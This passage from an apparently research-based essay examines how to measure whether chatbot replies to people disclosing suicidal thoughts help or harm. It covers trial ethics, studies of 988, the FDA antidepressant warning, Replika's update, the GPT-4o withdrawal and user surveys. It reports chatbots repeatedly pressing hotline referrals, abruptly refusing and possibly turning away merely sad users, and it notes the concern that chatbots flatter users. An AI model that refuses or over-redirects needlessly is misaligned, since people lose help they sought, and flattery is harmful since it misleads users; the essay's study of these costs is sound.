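A trial on RallyPoint, a social network for US service members and veterans, fell far short of its target. Harvard University's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* describes a test of the same kind of exercise that Jaroszewski and colleagues tried on Koko, and Matthew Nock worked on both. An algorithm would flag posts that mentioned suicidal thoughts or behavior. Everyone whose post was flagged would get the site's usual message about crisis services, and a random half would also get information addressing their reasons for not seeking help.

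*Using social media to help reduce suicide risk among servicemembers and veterans* describes a plan to enroll 1,000 people in a trial. The trial began in November 2023 and ended in March 2025 with 29 enrolled. At that rate, reaching 1,000 would have taken about 45 years. Harvard University said it stopped the trial because recruitment was slow. A related Harvard trial of peer support on the same social network also ended early.

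Large chatbot developers don't have this problem. If one in 20 of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate had agreed in advance to take part in research, 60,000 people would become eligible in a single week. A trial that measures suicide attempts needs about 96,000 in total. Academic researchers can recruit volunteers and give them a chatbot, but only developers can change the replies people get from the chatbot they already confide in.

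Developers are less able to find out what happens afterward. Simon and colleagues could do so because their patients belonged to health systems that held their medical records. They also used insurance claims, to catch treatment elsewhere, and state death records. A chatbot developer knows little more about a user than an email address. Participants would have to give their names and dates of birth and allow an independent research center to match them with claims and death records. The center could hold the list of assignments and publish only totals for each group, which would keep medical files from the developer and chats from the insurer. The trial would miss people who use chatbots anonymously or have no insurance, some of whom may have the fewest alternatives.

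An independent center would also reduce the temptation to withhold a bad result. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told Gizmodo in *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that failed experiments in his field tend to go unpublished. Registering the trial before it starts would make it harder for a company to withhold one.

No developer appears to have published a trial of this kind by December 2026. In October 2026, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* stated that nobody had tested which kinds of continued engagement best support help-seeking. A review by Kelly, Franz and Gutman calls for studies that follow people's clinical outcomes after a chatbot's reply. Companies have published other kinds of studies. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) evaluates the safety of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, on real conversations.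 In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026), Glasner, Michero and Stewart introduced a protocol that brings in human clinicians when a mental health chatbot detects suicidal thoughts. Such studies can describe what happened under a policy but can't show what would have happened under another.

In the closest published comparison, a trial by Cohen and colleagues on Koko, 374 people received either a crisis number or a one-minute exercise that built a safety plan and ended with the number. Ten minutes later, hopelessness had fallen further in the exercise group. But the exercise was a fixed script, and ten minutes is too short to tell whether anyone was safer.

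### The ethics of randomizing replies

Koko is also the standard example of how not to experiment on people in distress. In October 2022, it let volunteers on its peer support service answer users with messages drafted by OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which the volunteers could edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people received these messages. When co-founder Robert Morris described the test on Twitter the following January, he wrote that the approach stopped working "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine", and readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. Morris told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team, and that each message carried a label saying it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

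Labeling messages does not amount to getting consent. Morris told NBC News, in *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), that people could opt out only by not reading the message. No ethics board had reviewed the test. Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Morris argued the test would be exempt from consent rules because he did not plan to publish the results. Private US companies that receive no federal money and seek no drug or device approval generally have no legal duty to follow those rules anyway. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan said in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* that tests on people with mental health problems need their clear consent and independent review.

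Koko's test was also poor science. Morris reported that users rated the AI-assisted messages higher, but volunteers chose when to use an AI draft, so the higher ratings might reflect which volunteers used the drafts or which problems they used them for. He told NBC he had no official data to share. Researchers usually justify an experiment's risks by what others can learn from it, and others could learn very little from this one.

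Consent is harder to obtain in a crisis than in most research. Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, points out that people in crisis may be unable to read or understand terms of service, and argues that hidden experiments could make them less willing to seek help again. Both concerns apply to people who open ChatGPT, though his objection about people who expect a human and get a machine does not. Interrupting a disclosure with a consent form would itself be a kind of refusal, and many people would leave. Researchers can avoid this by asking users in advance, when they are calm, but those who agree may differ from those who don't.

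Simon and colleagues instead randomized patients without asking and sought consent only from those offered a program, because a trial limited to volunteers could not show how an offer affects people who would not volunteer. Ethics boards may waive consent when a study adds no more than minimal risk. The researchers argued that the patients' existing risk of suicide did not count as risk from the study, that the usual-care group would get the same care it would have got anyway, and that anyone could decline an offer. The boards agreed, and the skills training then appeared to increase self-harm. Sensible reviewers had misjudged the risk, which is a reason to be wary of waivers for crisis research. But the same misjudgment could have led the health systems to give the training to everyone, with no comparison group to reveal the harm.

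A trial is also hard to defend if experts already know which reply is better. Kaveladze and colleagues would presumably object to giving anyone only a hotline card, and many of the professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed would object to leaving someone in crisis with a chatbot. Research ethicists usually ask whether the expert community as a whole is uncertain, and a community this divided seems to meet that standard. Platformer reports that the clinicians advising OpenAI disagreed as much as 29% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* describes showing a crisis number as the accepted "safe response" even though there is little evidence that it works.

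This uncertainty doesn't apply to every comparison. Hardly anyone would defend a bare refusal with no crisis number, so no trial should include one. If most clinicians came to agree that a chatbot should at least ask about safety, trials shouldn't include a card-alone group either. Researchers could then compare two kinds of conversation, such as one that keeps returning to the referral and one that drops it until the person says something that invites it.

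Supporters of trials reply that developers already apply untested policies to everyone. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to make hotline referrals, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes to how ChatGPT handles risk that emerges over a conversation. Users did not consent to these policies as experiments, and if one of them increases suicide attempts, nobody will find out. It seems odd to require more justification for testing a new policy on half of users than for giving it to all of them without measuring the result.

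The reply has limits, because a developer that adopts the policy it believes is best is trying to help each user, whereas one that assigns policies by chance puts learning ahead of its judgment about what would help them. This matters less if the developer has no good grounds for that judgment, or if it was going to change the policy anyway. If a change was already planned, the developer could release the new policy to a random half of eligible users first, while the other half temporarily kept the old one. Waiting 18 months for data on suicide attempts would be a long delay if the new policy is better. An independent board could compare the groups every few months, as one did for harm in the trial by Simon and colleagues, and stop the trial early if either group was clearly doing worse.

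## What changes in access and policy reveal

Companies and governments often change who can reach a chatbot or a crisis line, for reasons unrelated to how any one user feels. In July 2022 the United States gave its crisis line a three-digit number, and in February 2023 a companion app dropped a popular feature after a regulator's order. Such changes can affect millions of people, enough for researchers to study effects on deaths. But the changes aren't randomly assigned, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them.

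### Three ways to replace a control group

Suppose a state requires chatbots to answer any mention of suicide with a hotline redirect, and suicide attempts there rise from 100 per 100,000 people in the year before the law to 110 in the year after.

A researcher can compare attempts after the law with a projection of the state's earlier trend, a design known as an interrupted time series. If attempts had been rising by 4 a year, the projection is 104 and the law's estimated effect is 6 extra attempts. This assumes that the old trend would have continued without the law and that nothing else changed at about the same time. If a recession began in the same month, the estimate would include its effect too.

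The researcher can also compare places. If attempts in a neighboring state without the law rose from 90 to 97, the difference-in-differences estimate is

(110 − 100) − (97 − 90) = 3

A recession that hit both states equally now cancels out. The key assumption is "parallel trends", meaning that both states would have changed by the same amount without the law. The law must also have no effect in the neighboring state. If companies respond by changing their chatbots nationwide, people in both states get the redirect, and the estimate will be close to zero however much harm redirects do.

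If the law covers only minors, the researcher can compare people a few months short of 18 with people a few months past it. This regression discontinuity design assumes that people on either side of the cut-off would have similar outcomes under the same rule. The assumption fails if something else changes at 18, such as a move to adult mental health services. The result also applies only near the cut-off, so it is weak evidence about 13-year-olds.

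The estimates of 6 and 3 are both calculated correctly from the same attempts. They differ because the two designs attribute different things to the law. Two studies of 988 published in 2026 disagree for much the same reason.

### Two answers about 988

American chatbots usually send people in crisis to 988, so a redirect does more good if the line prevents deaths. When 988 replaced the old ten-digit number, the government also spent more than $1.5 billion on expanding crisis centers and their staff.

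Patel, Liu and Jena (2026) projected a past trend in a research letter in JAMA, which AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes in detail. They fitted a model to suicides since 1999 and projected how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died between July 2022 and December 2024. The projection was 39,901, with a margin of error of about 980 either way. The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 fewer, or 11.0%. (The Associated Press story, Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, gives the ages as 15 to 23, but the letter covers 15 to 34.)

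The researchers ran several checks:

| Group | Deaths compared with the projection |
|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | 11.0% lower |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where answered calls grew most (by 146%) | 18.2% lower |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where answered calls grew least (by 24%) | 10.6% lower |
| Ages 65 and over, who use 988 less | 4.5% lower |
| Cancer deaths, which 988 cannot affect | No significant change |
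| Young people in England, which had no similar launch | No similar fall |

The cancer check tests the method, because a model that also projected too many cancer deaths would be suspect. Deaths were further below projections in states where calls grew more, which looks like a dose-response relationship, but they were still 10.6% below projections where calls hardly grew. A straight line through the two groups of states implies that a state with no growth in calls would have had about 9% fewer deaths than projected. This is a crude calculation from two points, and 988 also answers texts and chats, but it suggests that most of the 11% difference did not come from additional answered calls.

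The number of people who contacted the line is another reason to doubt the estimate. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) counts 23.3 million contacts from the launch to March 2026, excluding calls passed to the Veterans Crisis Line. Subtracting a little over 600,000 for each month after December 2024 leaves roughly 14 million in the 30 months that Patel and colleagues studied. The old line received 277,407 contacts in the month before the launch, and at that rate it would have received about 8.3 million over the same 30 months. The launch therefore added roughly 5.7 million contacts, or 3.8 million people at 1.5 contacts each. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of those people would otherwise have died by suicide. Saving all of them would have prevented about 3,800 deaths, fewer than the estimated 4,372. If the risk was one in 200, preventing just under a quarter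 of their deaths would be enough, but these new users would then account for about 15% of all American suicides, which seems high. However, 988 may also have served its existing callers better or helped people who never called.

Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, compared states by how many calls routed to their crisis centers had gone unanswered in the state before 988. The new funding had the most room to help where that number was largest, and those states did go on to answer more calls and a larger share of them. If this saved lives, suicides should have fallen further there than in states that had already been answering nearly every call. The researchers found no detectable difference, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions. They also found no significant improvement in the population's mental health.

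### How both studies can be right

We can write the change in a state's suicides after July 2022 as the sum of three parts:

change = *O* + *N* + *L* × gap

*O* is everything other than 988 that changed nationwide, *N* is any effect of 988 that reached all states equally, and *L* is the extra effect for each unit of a state's capacity gap. Patel and colleagues estimate the whole sum. Hansen and colleagues estimate only *L*, because *O* and *N* are the same in every state and cancel out. If *L* is zero, both studies can be correct, and the 11% is *O* + *N*. Neither study separates *O* from *N*, so 988 could have saved thousands of people or nobody.

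There are good reasons to think *N* could be larger than zero. A short number is easier to remember, and the publicity around it reached every state. KFF also explains that calls not answered in a caller's own state go to national backup centers, whose counselors can help but may know less about local services. Many callers in states with large gaps were probably already reaching someone, so the study by Hansen and colleagues may have measured the difference between local and distant counselors more than the difference between a counselor and nobody.

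*O* could be large too. Suicide among young Americans had been rising for much of the previous two decades, and the projection continues that rise. If the rise was about to level off anyway, deaths would have been below the projection even without 988. Patel and colleagues got similar results when they left the pandemic years out of the baseline, but that check still assumes the earlier rise would have continued. Other crisis services may also have grown, though the evidence is mixed. KFF cites a survey in which state agencies reported 40% more mobile crisis visits than in 2022. Healthcare Innovation's *Study: Most Mental Health Crisis Services Did Not Increase With 988 Launch* reports that the share of treatment facilities offering such visits fell from 22% to 21%.

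Age may explain part of the disagreement. The 4,372 deaths are 11% of those projected at ages 15 to 34 but only about 3.4% of suicides at all ages, so an effect confined to young people would be harder to find in overall mortality.

Hansen and colleagues' comparison is less likely to reflect coincidence, because the capacity gaps existed before 988 launched. Growth in calls came afterward, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that states that promoted 988 heavily may have improved other services at the same time. Patel told the Associated Press that the investment "has translated into measurable reductions" in suicide, but a projection cannot establish that. There is fairly strong evidence that extra local capacity did not reduce deaths in the short run, but it is still uncertain whether the launch as a whole reduced them.

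Several analyses could narrow this down:

- Researchers could compare states by capacity gap for ages 15 to 34 only, which would remove the difference in ages.
- They could run the projection from false launch dates, such as July 2012 or July 2016. If it often "finds" a shortfall of about 11% when nothing happened, the real result means little.
- They could use the phone fees that 12 states have introduced to fund 988. *N* cancels out here too, but the fees started at different times, so a coincidence in one year would matter less. *Design considerations for developing measures of policy implementation* describes a planned study of this kind, which will look at suicide attempts and emergency visits as well as deaths.
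- They could study a loss of service. In July 2025 the government closed 988's specialized line for LGBTQ+ young people, which had handled about 10% of all contacts. Death certificates don't record sexual orientation, so this would have to rely on surveys about suicide attempts.

### A safety warning that may have reduced care

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) warning on antidepressants is a closer parallel to a cautious response policy. In 2004 the agency pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% on placebo, and none died by suicide. The FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and extended it to young adults in 2007. The agency told doctors to watch patients closely but did not tell them to stop prescribing.

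*Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior after FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) examined the records of 11 US health care organizations. Like Patel and colleagues, the researchers compared what happened with a projection of earlier trends. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the projection for adolescents, 24% below for young adults, and 14.5% below for older adults, to whom the warning did not apply. The researchers had no reliable count of suicide attempts, so they used a diagnosis code for a type of injury that is often self-inflicted. These injuries were 22% above the projection for adolescents and 34% above for young adults, or about 2 and 4 more injuries per 100,000 people, respectively. Deaths by suicide did not change in any age group.

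Critics objected mainly to the proxy. In *Study Findings on FDA Antidepressant Warnings and Suicide Attempts in Young People*, Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014) argued that the code includes accidents and misses many attempts. Neither hospital data that recorded intent nor a national survey of high school students showed a comparable rise.

Soumerai and colleagues (2024) later reviewed this research in *Intended and Unintended Outcomes after FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*. Of 34 studies, 11 met their standards for design. Only one checked whether doctors monitored patients more closely, as the FDA intended, and it found no increase. Several found fewer visits for depression, fewer diagnoses and fewer prescriptions, followed by increases in the proxy for suicide attempts and in suicide deaths. The reviewers want the FDA to reconsider the warning. Soumerai also worked on the study by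 Lu and colleagues, so the review is not an independent check on it.

Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry had already argued in *Duty to Warn* (2020) that population trends are weak evidence when randomized trials show that antidepressants increase suicidal behavior in young people. Youth suicide also kept rising as prescribing to young people recovered, which is hard to explain if undertreatment was the main cause.

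The fall in treatment after the antidepressant warning is the best-supported finding, and it extended even to adults whom the warning did not cover. A chatbot policy could have a similar effect if a rule written for people in danger also led chatbots to turn away people who were only sad. The evidence that deaths rose is much weaker. Even if they did, this need not contradict the trials, because a drug can increase risk for a few patients while a warning leaves many others untreated. The analogy is also limited because researchers had tested antidepressants in randomized trials before the warning, while trials have found little evidence that ordinary conversations with a general chatbot bring lasting relief.

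### What happened when companion chatbots changed

Replika is an app that offers an AI friend or partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay worldwide, without notice. Companions that had returned users' affection now answered it with "let's change the subject". These refusals were abrupt and unexplained and started on a known date, but they concerned intimacy rather than disclosures of suicidal thoughts.

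In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Before the update, positive and negative posts were about equally common. Afterward there were 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points, compared with a 1-point fall in early 2022, which the researchers checked to rule out a seasonal pattern. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious mental health problems, and in 32 of them the poster attributed their struggles to changes in their Replika.

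This is good evidence that the update upset people, but weak evidence about how many became ill. The number of posts per day quadrupled, and people who barely noticed the change had no reason to write about it, so the people who posted in February were probably not comparable to those who posted in January. De Freitas and colleagues call this part of their work correlational. Replika gave existing users the feature back in late March. If losing it caused the distress, the distress should have eased then, but the data end in February.

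Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied people who had started using Replika. They matched 1,984 users with three groups of Reddit users who had similar posting histories, and compared how each group's language changed over a year. The comparison groups were people who used general chatbots, people who used voice assistants, and people who had not posted about AI assistants. The share of Replika users' posts that a classifier marked as expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points relative to the three groups. Language about loneliness and depression also increased.

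Together, the two studies seem to show that people get worse both when they start using Replika and when they lose part of it. Both can be true, since someone can come to depend on a companion and suffer when it changes, even if they would have been better off without it. But another likely explanation for Yuan and colleagues' result is that people often turn to a companion because their lives are getting worse. Matching on earlier posts can't account for a breakup that happened last week. The researchers also identified users from posts made since January 2023 and dated each person's start from their first post in a Replika forum. Some of those users may have first posted during the turmoil of February, so the changes measured after their "start" would partly reflect the removal.

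*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) covers many such disruptions, using about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 companion communities. It tracks expressions of grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. Data from three unaffected communities help predict what would have happened without the disruption, which is better than relying on a single control year. Two weeks is long enough to capture shock but not recovery or lasting harm. Like all studies of posts, it also cannot follow people who stop posting, so a community's average improves when someone in despair leaves.

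### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o affected far more people, but it happened in stages, which Wu (2026) traces in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default and removed access to GPT-4o, then restored it after users protested. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep it, which document why people objected but cannot show how the change affected their health.

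Many of these users said that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations, and a language model scored the replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5-mini scored almost the same for empathy (8.73 and 8.83). GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis (9.20, compared with 8.41) but somewhat more likely to give advice beyond its competence. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. The test did not measure how users felt, and many of them moved to larger models than GPT-5-mini. Still, the results show how the withdrawal could have either raised or lowered users' risk, since they lost a familiar model but gained one that was more alert to crises.

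*Large Language Lovers* (2026) used an interrupted time series to examine how sentiment and topics shifted around the August update in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. The 41,867 posts and comments it analyzed came partly from a ranking of the most popular posts. Popular posts probably overrepresent strong reactions, so the sample is a poor measure of how the average member felt.

OpenAI could run a much better study with its own records. According to Keeman and Keeman, the company restored GPT-4o for paying users in August 2025, so it could compare how paying and free users of the model fared in the following weeks. The main threat to this comparison is that the free users most attached to GPT-4o could subscribe to get it back, which would remove the people most affected from the free group. The model's final retirement in February is less useful. If ChatGPT was already sending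 many emotional conversations to other models, removing GPT-4o had the least effect on the conversations most relevant here.

### Age limits, outages and state laws

Character.AI, a platform where people talk with user-made AI characters, is the most obvious case for comparing people on either side of an age limit. The company announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). No published study appears to have measured how this affected teenagers' mental health. Some described it as a loss. In posts analyzed in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), one user wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health until an age restriction locked them out.

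Researchers could compare users aged 17 and a half with users aged 18 and a half. Because other things also change at 18, they should subtract the gap that existed between these ages before November 2025. Several things would blur the result:

- **Gradual change.** Minors already had a two-hour daily limit in the weeks before the ban, as Jones notes in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*.
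- **False ages.** *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the platform's age checks as weak.
- **Switching.** The company's chief executive accepted that some teenagers might move to other chatbots, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.
- **Other changes at 18.** In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17 with stronger protections around suicide, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) reports. From then on, a gap at 18 could come from either product.

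Teenagers who give a false age or switch to another chatbot dilute the estimate. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes this problem in its study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which compared software developers in Italy with those elsewhere. The Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% right after the ban, but some had probably kept using ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Unlike giving a false age, switching is part of what a ban does, so a legislator would want to include teenagers who switch, but a researcher measuring the value of conversation would not.

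Deaths would be too rare to show the ban's effect. Suppose a country has 400 suicides a year among 17-year-olds, a tenth of them among people who had used the platform, and the ban changed those users' risk by a quarter. The ban would then cause or prevent 10 deaths a year, while chance alone moves the total by up to about 40 in either direction. Researchers would have to use more common outcomes, such as emergency visits or survey answers about suicidal thoughts.

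Outages avoid some of these problems because they are sudden and end within hours. They could show whether people who lose access to a chatbot turn to a crisis line. OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million people a week comes to about 7,100 an hour. If a fifth are in the United States and 2% of those cut off contact 988 instead, a three-hour outage would add about 86 contacts. At KFF's recent figure of roughly 700,000 contacts a month, 988 receives about 2,900 in three hours, and that number typically varies by about 50 by chance alone. One outage would therefore prove little, but ten together could reveal the effect if researchers compared each with the same hours in other weeks. The design would miss people who opened another chatbot or waited.

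Researchers could use difference-in-differences to study the effects of state chatbot laws. Illinois restricts the use of AI for therapy, California requires companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol, and Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* takes this approach to school phone bans, comparing states with and without them using a national survey of about 11,500 teenagers a year. That is about 230 per state, of whom only a handful will have told a chatbot about a crisis, so a similar study of chatbot laws would need a much larger survey. Many of the states that regulate chatbots may also restrict phones in schools, which would make the effects of the two policies hard to separate.

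The larger obstacle is that a company may find it simpler to follow the strictest law everywhere. California's rule would then change replies in Texas too, and comparing the two states would not show its effect. Illinois may be more informative. If a mental health app blocks people there but still serves people across the border in Indiana, access differs between two similar places. But Illinois residents can still talk to ChatGPT, so the comparison would show only the effect of losing a specialized app.

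None of these changes isolates the effect of a single reply to someone in distress, but developers' software may already make that possible. Some chatbots display a crisis banner or switch models when a classifier's risk score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, people who score 0.79 and 0.81 have written almost equally worrying messages, but only those who score 0.81 get the banner or the switch. Comparing the two groups would show its effect without withholding anything that people would otherwise have received. A developer could check within days whether people just above the threshold contacted a crisis line more often or left the conversation sooner. The results would apply only to borderline messages, not to someone who states a plan outright, whose score would be far above the threshold.

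## What users say about help and harm

Researchers can ask someone who confided in a chatbot what happened, how it felt, and what would have happened otherwise. If they ask the invented user who has lost a job, "Did you call anyone that night?", phone records could confirm the answer. "Did the conversation help?" is a question about a feeling, which the user knows better than anyone else. But the user can only guess at the answer to "Would you have tried to kill yourself without the conversation?", and no record could confirm it, because the question is about something that never took place.

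Only users' answers about what would have happened without the conversation are direct evidence of prevented harm, and those answers are the least reliable. Most surveys cover use and satisfaction instead.

### People who turned to AI in a crisis

Ajmani and colleagues collected detailed accounts from 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis. They recruited participants in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and gave each a $50 gift card. Participants described their most memorable experience, which for two-thirds was with ChatGPT. About 40% of the crises followed trouble with another person, such as a partner's infidelity, and 28% followed a worsening of an existing condition. Only four people described active suicidal thoughts.

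Forty-two of the 53 users (79.2%) were satisfied with the conversation. The most common use was venting (44%), followed by asking for advice (19%). Afterward, 22% tried a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative, and 16% went to sleep.

Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. More than half (52.8%) had never tried a helpline, and of the 25 who had, only three said they would often or always be likely to use one in a crisis. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep without calling.

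That account shows that repeated referrals can upset someone, but not how often they do. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that referring people from a chatbot to helplines does not lead them to call. Their result fits the low calling rates in larger studies, but it is weak evidence by itself. The number of people who received a referral is unknown, and even if all 53 did, nobody calling would be compatible with a true calling rate of up to about 7%.

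It is also unclear how much the chatbots contributed to what people did next. One respondent called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" because it calmed them enough to call their regular therapist in the morning, but someone with a regular therapist might have called anyway. Respondents' circumstances are a better guide to what would have happened without the chatbot than their own judgments of it. The 32% who had no access to a professional or a peer at the time would probably have talked to nobody that night. Others had people available but feared being judged or becoming a burden, and what they would have done is less clear.

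### Thirty students who credited Replika

The best-known figure on prevented harm comes from Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. In late 2021 they surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the companion app Replika for more than a month. Thirty students (3.0%) wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that on at least one occasion it had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life."

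The paper's abstract describes this result as Replika halting suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide). This is a weaker claim, because most people who have such thoughts do not attempt suicide. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, cites the weaker version and gives the figure as 3% of "Replika users".

The usual margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is

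p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With *p* = 0.030 and *n* = 1,006, the interval runs from roughly 2% to 4%. It accounts for chance in who ended up in the sample, but it assumes that the students who answered were typical of all students using Replika and that the 30 were right about what would have happened. If either assumption is wrong, the resulting error could easily be larger than one percentage point.

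Maples and colleagues emailed randomly chosen users, but those users decided whether to take the 40-to-60-minute survey for a $20 gift card. If, for example, students who believed Replika had saved them were three times as likely to respond as other students, the true share would be about 1%, well outside the interval. The researchers warn of selection bias.

We can also check whether 30 prevented attempts is plausible. *Contribution of perceived loneliness to suicidal thoughts among French university students*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, reports suicidal thoughts in 27.2% of lonely students and 7.3% of the others. About 90% of the Replika students were lonely. If the French rates applied to the Replika students, around 250 of them would have had suicidal thoughts. In Simon and colleagues' trial of online skills training, 2.6% of the usual-care patients, who all had frequent suicidal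 thoughts, harmed themselves or died by suicide within 18 months. At that rate, about 7 of the 250 students would have done so.

This comparison is rough because medical records miss untreated injuries, young people attempt suicide more often than older adults, and the two studies of students measured loneliness differently. Still, the comparison gives a reason to doubt that all 30 would have made an attempt. The count of 30 could also be too low, since other students with the same experience may not have mentioned it without being asked.

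Even if every account is correct, the survey doesn't show which part of Replika's response helped. At the time, the app immediately referred users to a crisis line or similar service if they typed certain words related to suicide, depression or abuse. Clinical psychologists had also written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges. The students may have benefited from the conversation, the referral or both, so the 3% isn't evidence that a supportive conversation works better than a hotline redirect.

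### What larger surveys add

Young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice mostly say it helps. For *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025. Of those who had sought advice from AI when sad, angry or nervous, 92.7% found it somewhat or very helpful. In the team's November 2025 survey, the share was 91.7%, with 66.7% finding the advice somewhat helpful and only 25.0% finding it very helpful.

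The only other answer available in November was "not helpful", so teenagers harmed by the advice had no way to report the harm. About 184 respondents had sought advice, and the 8.3% who found it unhelpful were roughly 15 people, too few to show what went wrong. McBain and colleagues also caution that users may rate a chatbot highly because it flatters them.

*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, conducted in October 2025. About 35% used AI for mental health support at least weekly, and 5.5% were heavy users, for example because they used it every day. People who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users. This doesn't show whether heavy use made them worse, since people in more distress have more reason to seek support.

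Ueda and colleagues also asked 511 people who had both used AI for support and seen a mental health professional whether their visits had changed. Of these, 28.4% said they had seen professionals less often since starting to use AI. AI may not have caused the drop, because people often stop therapy when they have finished it or can no longer afford it. In the Mexican trial described earlier, which compared women with and without access to an app, access led to more therapy.

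Two of these studies asked about turning to a chatbot with suicidal thoughts. Ueda and colleagues randomly assigned half their respondents to imagine having such thoughts and the other half to imagine a mental health concern. Each person then rated AI tools and human professionals as sources of help. Overall, people viewed professionals more favorably, but heavy users of AI viewed the two almost equally well. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help for suicidal thoughts. They were less inclined to turn to a chatbot than to people they knew or to professionals. Once the researchers adjusted for general willingness to seek help, participants who were more willing to use a chatbot were less willing to contact friends. These are intentions,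 however, and someone who intends to call a friend may feel differently when the time comes.

The largest survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covers companionship more broadly. It included about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Companion users were lonelier than other respondents. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness led people to AI, whether AI affected their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

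Surveying the same people twice can help with this problem, because researchers can see how they were doing earlier. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those still using them intensively at follow-up had somewhat lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start.

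Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this association to heavy users spending less time with other people in person. Through that route, someone whose chatbot use at follow-up was one standard deviation higher would have an estimated well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the influence may run the other way. For example, someone whose friends moved away during the year may have turned to a chatbot because they had less company.

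### Which way the answers err

Several biases affect these surveys, and they do not all favor the chatbot:

| Source of error | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Satisfied users are readier to volunteer | Overstates how many people chatbots help |
| People who have died cannot answer | Hides the most serious harm |
| People whom a chatbot refused may have stopped using it | Hides the cost of refusals |
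| Users credit the chatbot with a recovery that would have come anyway | Overstates prevented harm |
| Users who recovered may have moved on | Hides some of the benefit |
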